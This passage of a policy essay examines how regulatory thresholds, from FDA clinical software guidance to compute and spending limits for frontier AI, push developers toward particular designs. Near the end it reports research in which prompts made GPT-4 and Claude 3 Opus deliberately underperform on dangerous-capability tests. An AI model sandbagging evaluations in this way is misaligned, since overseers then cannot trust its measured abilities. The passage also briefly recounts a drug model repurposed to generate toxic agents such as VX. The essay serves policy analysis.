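In 2022 the FDA interpreted the law's exemption as requiring a list of options, so software that gave a single recommendation counted as a device. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics thought this forced developers to add artificial choices when clinical guidelines supported one best course. If they were right, the exemption changed designs without helping anyone. However, this is a law firm's account of a complaint, not a study of products.

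The 2026 guidance lets a tool give one recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not changed its reading of the law. It has only said that it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such tools, and it has not defined "clinically appropriate". These are some of its examples:

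| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Drafts a report from a radiologist's findings | Also analyzes the image |
| Suggests a care pathway for chronic back pain | Suggests one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death in the year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery from near real-time measurements |

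A developer can move a product from the right-hand column to the left by removing a function, which is a real design change. Nobody can count how many developers have done this, because exempt software does not have to appear in the FDA's records.

Being able to check a recommendation may not make it safer, either. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases and X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Deliberately biased AI predictions lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. When the software also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its prediction, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance. The FDA asks for fuller explanations than highlighted images, but busy doctors may not read them.

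In August 2026, the FDA suggested that it could assess the risk of generative AI medical devices on two axes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), which supports the idea, describes them as how independently a device acts and how consequential a wrong output would be. The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. If the FDA adopts the framework, developers of medical AI could face lighter requirements for devices that leave more decisions to people.

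### Proposals for AI in general

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed a broader version in the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre sorts AI systems by autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (the range of tasks) and intelligence (how well the system performs them). In Aguirre's view, the danger comes mainly from combining all three.

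| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Stricter safety case, including controllability and an off switch |
| 4 | Above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

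A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a set level. The tier 4 ban would last until countries agreed to lift it.

Aguirre would also make developers of systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous liable for any harm, even if they had taken reasonable care. Under a safe harbour, developers would face only ordinary liability if their system was weak, narrow or passive. "Narrow" means limited to a fixed and specified set of tasks, and "passive" means that the system can do little without direct human control, even after modest modification.

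*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes a safer design called "Scientist AI." One part of the system generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities instead of a single confident answer. The system would have no goals of its own and would not act in the world. The researchers suggest using it to speed up science and to check other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm and block the action if the probability was too high. Scientist AI is more a research plan than a legal category, and a law could reward the design only after somebody had built it and found a way to tell it from an ordinary chatbot.

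### How well the premises hold for AI

A system's autonomy is a reasonable guide to the risk that people lose control of it, but a poor guide to the risk of misuse. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues took a model their company used to find drugs and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. The model was narrow and passive, so it might have qualified for a safe harbour.

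Verification is difficult because connecting a tool to other software can turn it into an agent. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a programmer published Auto-GPT, which fed the model's answers back to it as new instructions and let it search the web, without changing GPT-4 itself. Aguirre's wording, "even under modest modification", would exclude such a model from the safe harbour. That addresses the difficulty, but very few capable general models would then qualify. The alternative is to regulate whoever makes the connection, which works better for a company selling an agent than for thousands of people running a downloaded model.

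Developers could also meet the legal criterion without making the system safer. If a rule exempted systems whose actions a person approves, a developer could add an approval button that users press without reading what they are approving. The list of options in medical software may have been such a response.

The competitiveness objection concerns the last two premises. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outcompete tools because they do not have to wait for people and can learn from their own actions. Suppose an agent would earn a developer $100 million more than a tool, and complying with the additional duties would cost $10 million. The developer will build the agent despite the exemption for tools.

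Aguirre replies that tools can provide most of what people want from AI, such as medical research and higher productivity. The duties Aguirre proposes for agents are also a much heavier burden than $10 million of paperwork, since strict liability could cost a developer more than the agent earns. But developers would then choose tools mainly to avoid that burden, and developers in countries without it would have an advantage, so the proposal depends on international agreement. The Scientist AI avoids part of this problem because a company could sell an agent and use the non-agentic system to check it.

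Regulators may also favour a design too early. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that rules on the best way to use a technology write today's assumptions into law. The FDA took more than three years to relax its preference for lists of options, in a field it knows well. But waiting can have consequences too. Bommasani and colleagues argue that early choices about design and governance can be hard to reverse, as they were for the internet. Their argument supports acting early only if the rule itself is easy to change.

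### Weakening the incentive at a limit

Policymakers who do not want to steer design can reduce the distortion from a limit by adding duties in steps as projects get larger. In the model of stopping at a limit, a cost of 2 at size 10 made projects of types 10 to 12 stop there, and the largest reduction in size was 2. Suppose the law instead adds a cost of 0.5 at each of sizes 10, 11, 12 and 13. Each step now shrinks only projects of types up to 1 above it, because 1²/2 = 0.5. Projects of types 10 to 14 shrink, but none by more than 1. If projects are spread evenly, the total value lost through shrinking falls by half. The drawbacks are more paperwork and four thresholds to argue about instead of one.

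If duties depended on capability tests, developers would have no regulatory reason to save compute. But Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that developers would then have a reason not to investigate dangerous abilities, and the public relies on developers for most of what it knows about those abilities. Developers could also deliberately make a model do badly on the tests. In 2024 van der Weij and colleagues showed that prompts could make GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus score worse on questions about dangerous knowledge while doing about as well on general ones. Requiring tests of every model above a low compute limit, and having outsiders run them, would reduce both problems.

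Regular updates keep a limit from becoming outdated, and the pesticide programme includes a form of this. But a company cannot be sure which duties will apply to its finished product, as with a compute limit tied to the largest training run.

### Duties on the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan, whose proposal the Carnegie Endowment published, would apply the rules to companies. Their illustrative law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this with American financial regulation, where many duties depend on an institution's size because its products change quickly.

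If the limit applied to companies rather than to individual models, a company above it would gain nothing by training a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10^25, because its duties would be the same. Regulators would not have to decide whether failed training runs or synthetic data count towards a model's compute, or when a modified model becomes a new one. The rules could also cover risks that do not come from any single model, such as poor protection of research secrets, or many small models working together.

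However, the proposal creates a new notch at $1 billion of spending. Suppose the duties cost $20 million a year and a company plans to spend $1.05 billion. It will cut $50 million of research if that research would have added less than $20 million to its profits. The sample definition covers only research aimed at broadly capable models, so work on narrow systems would not count towards the total. The company could therefore also stay under the limit by relabelling a project as narrow or actually moving researchers to one.

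Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a different form of evasion, in which a developer divides its spending among several companies. They argue that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that an attempt would be obvious because so few firms work at the frontier. The French evidence partly supports them, since firms near the 50-employee limit showed no sign of creating subsidiaries to stay below it.

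Their more serious concern is that the limit would miss dangerous models from smaller developers. An efficient company could stay under a spending limit, just as an efficient model can stay under a compute limit. If many firms could cheaply build a model that helps people make biological weapons, rules for the largest spenders would not be enough. The two authors acknowledge that they have no very good answer beyond making society more resilient to misuse.

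One suggested compromise would bring a whole company under the rules once it trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. A developer that already had such a model could no longer avoid the rules by keeping its next one small, but a newcomer would still have a reason to stop just below the limit.
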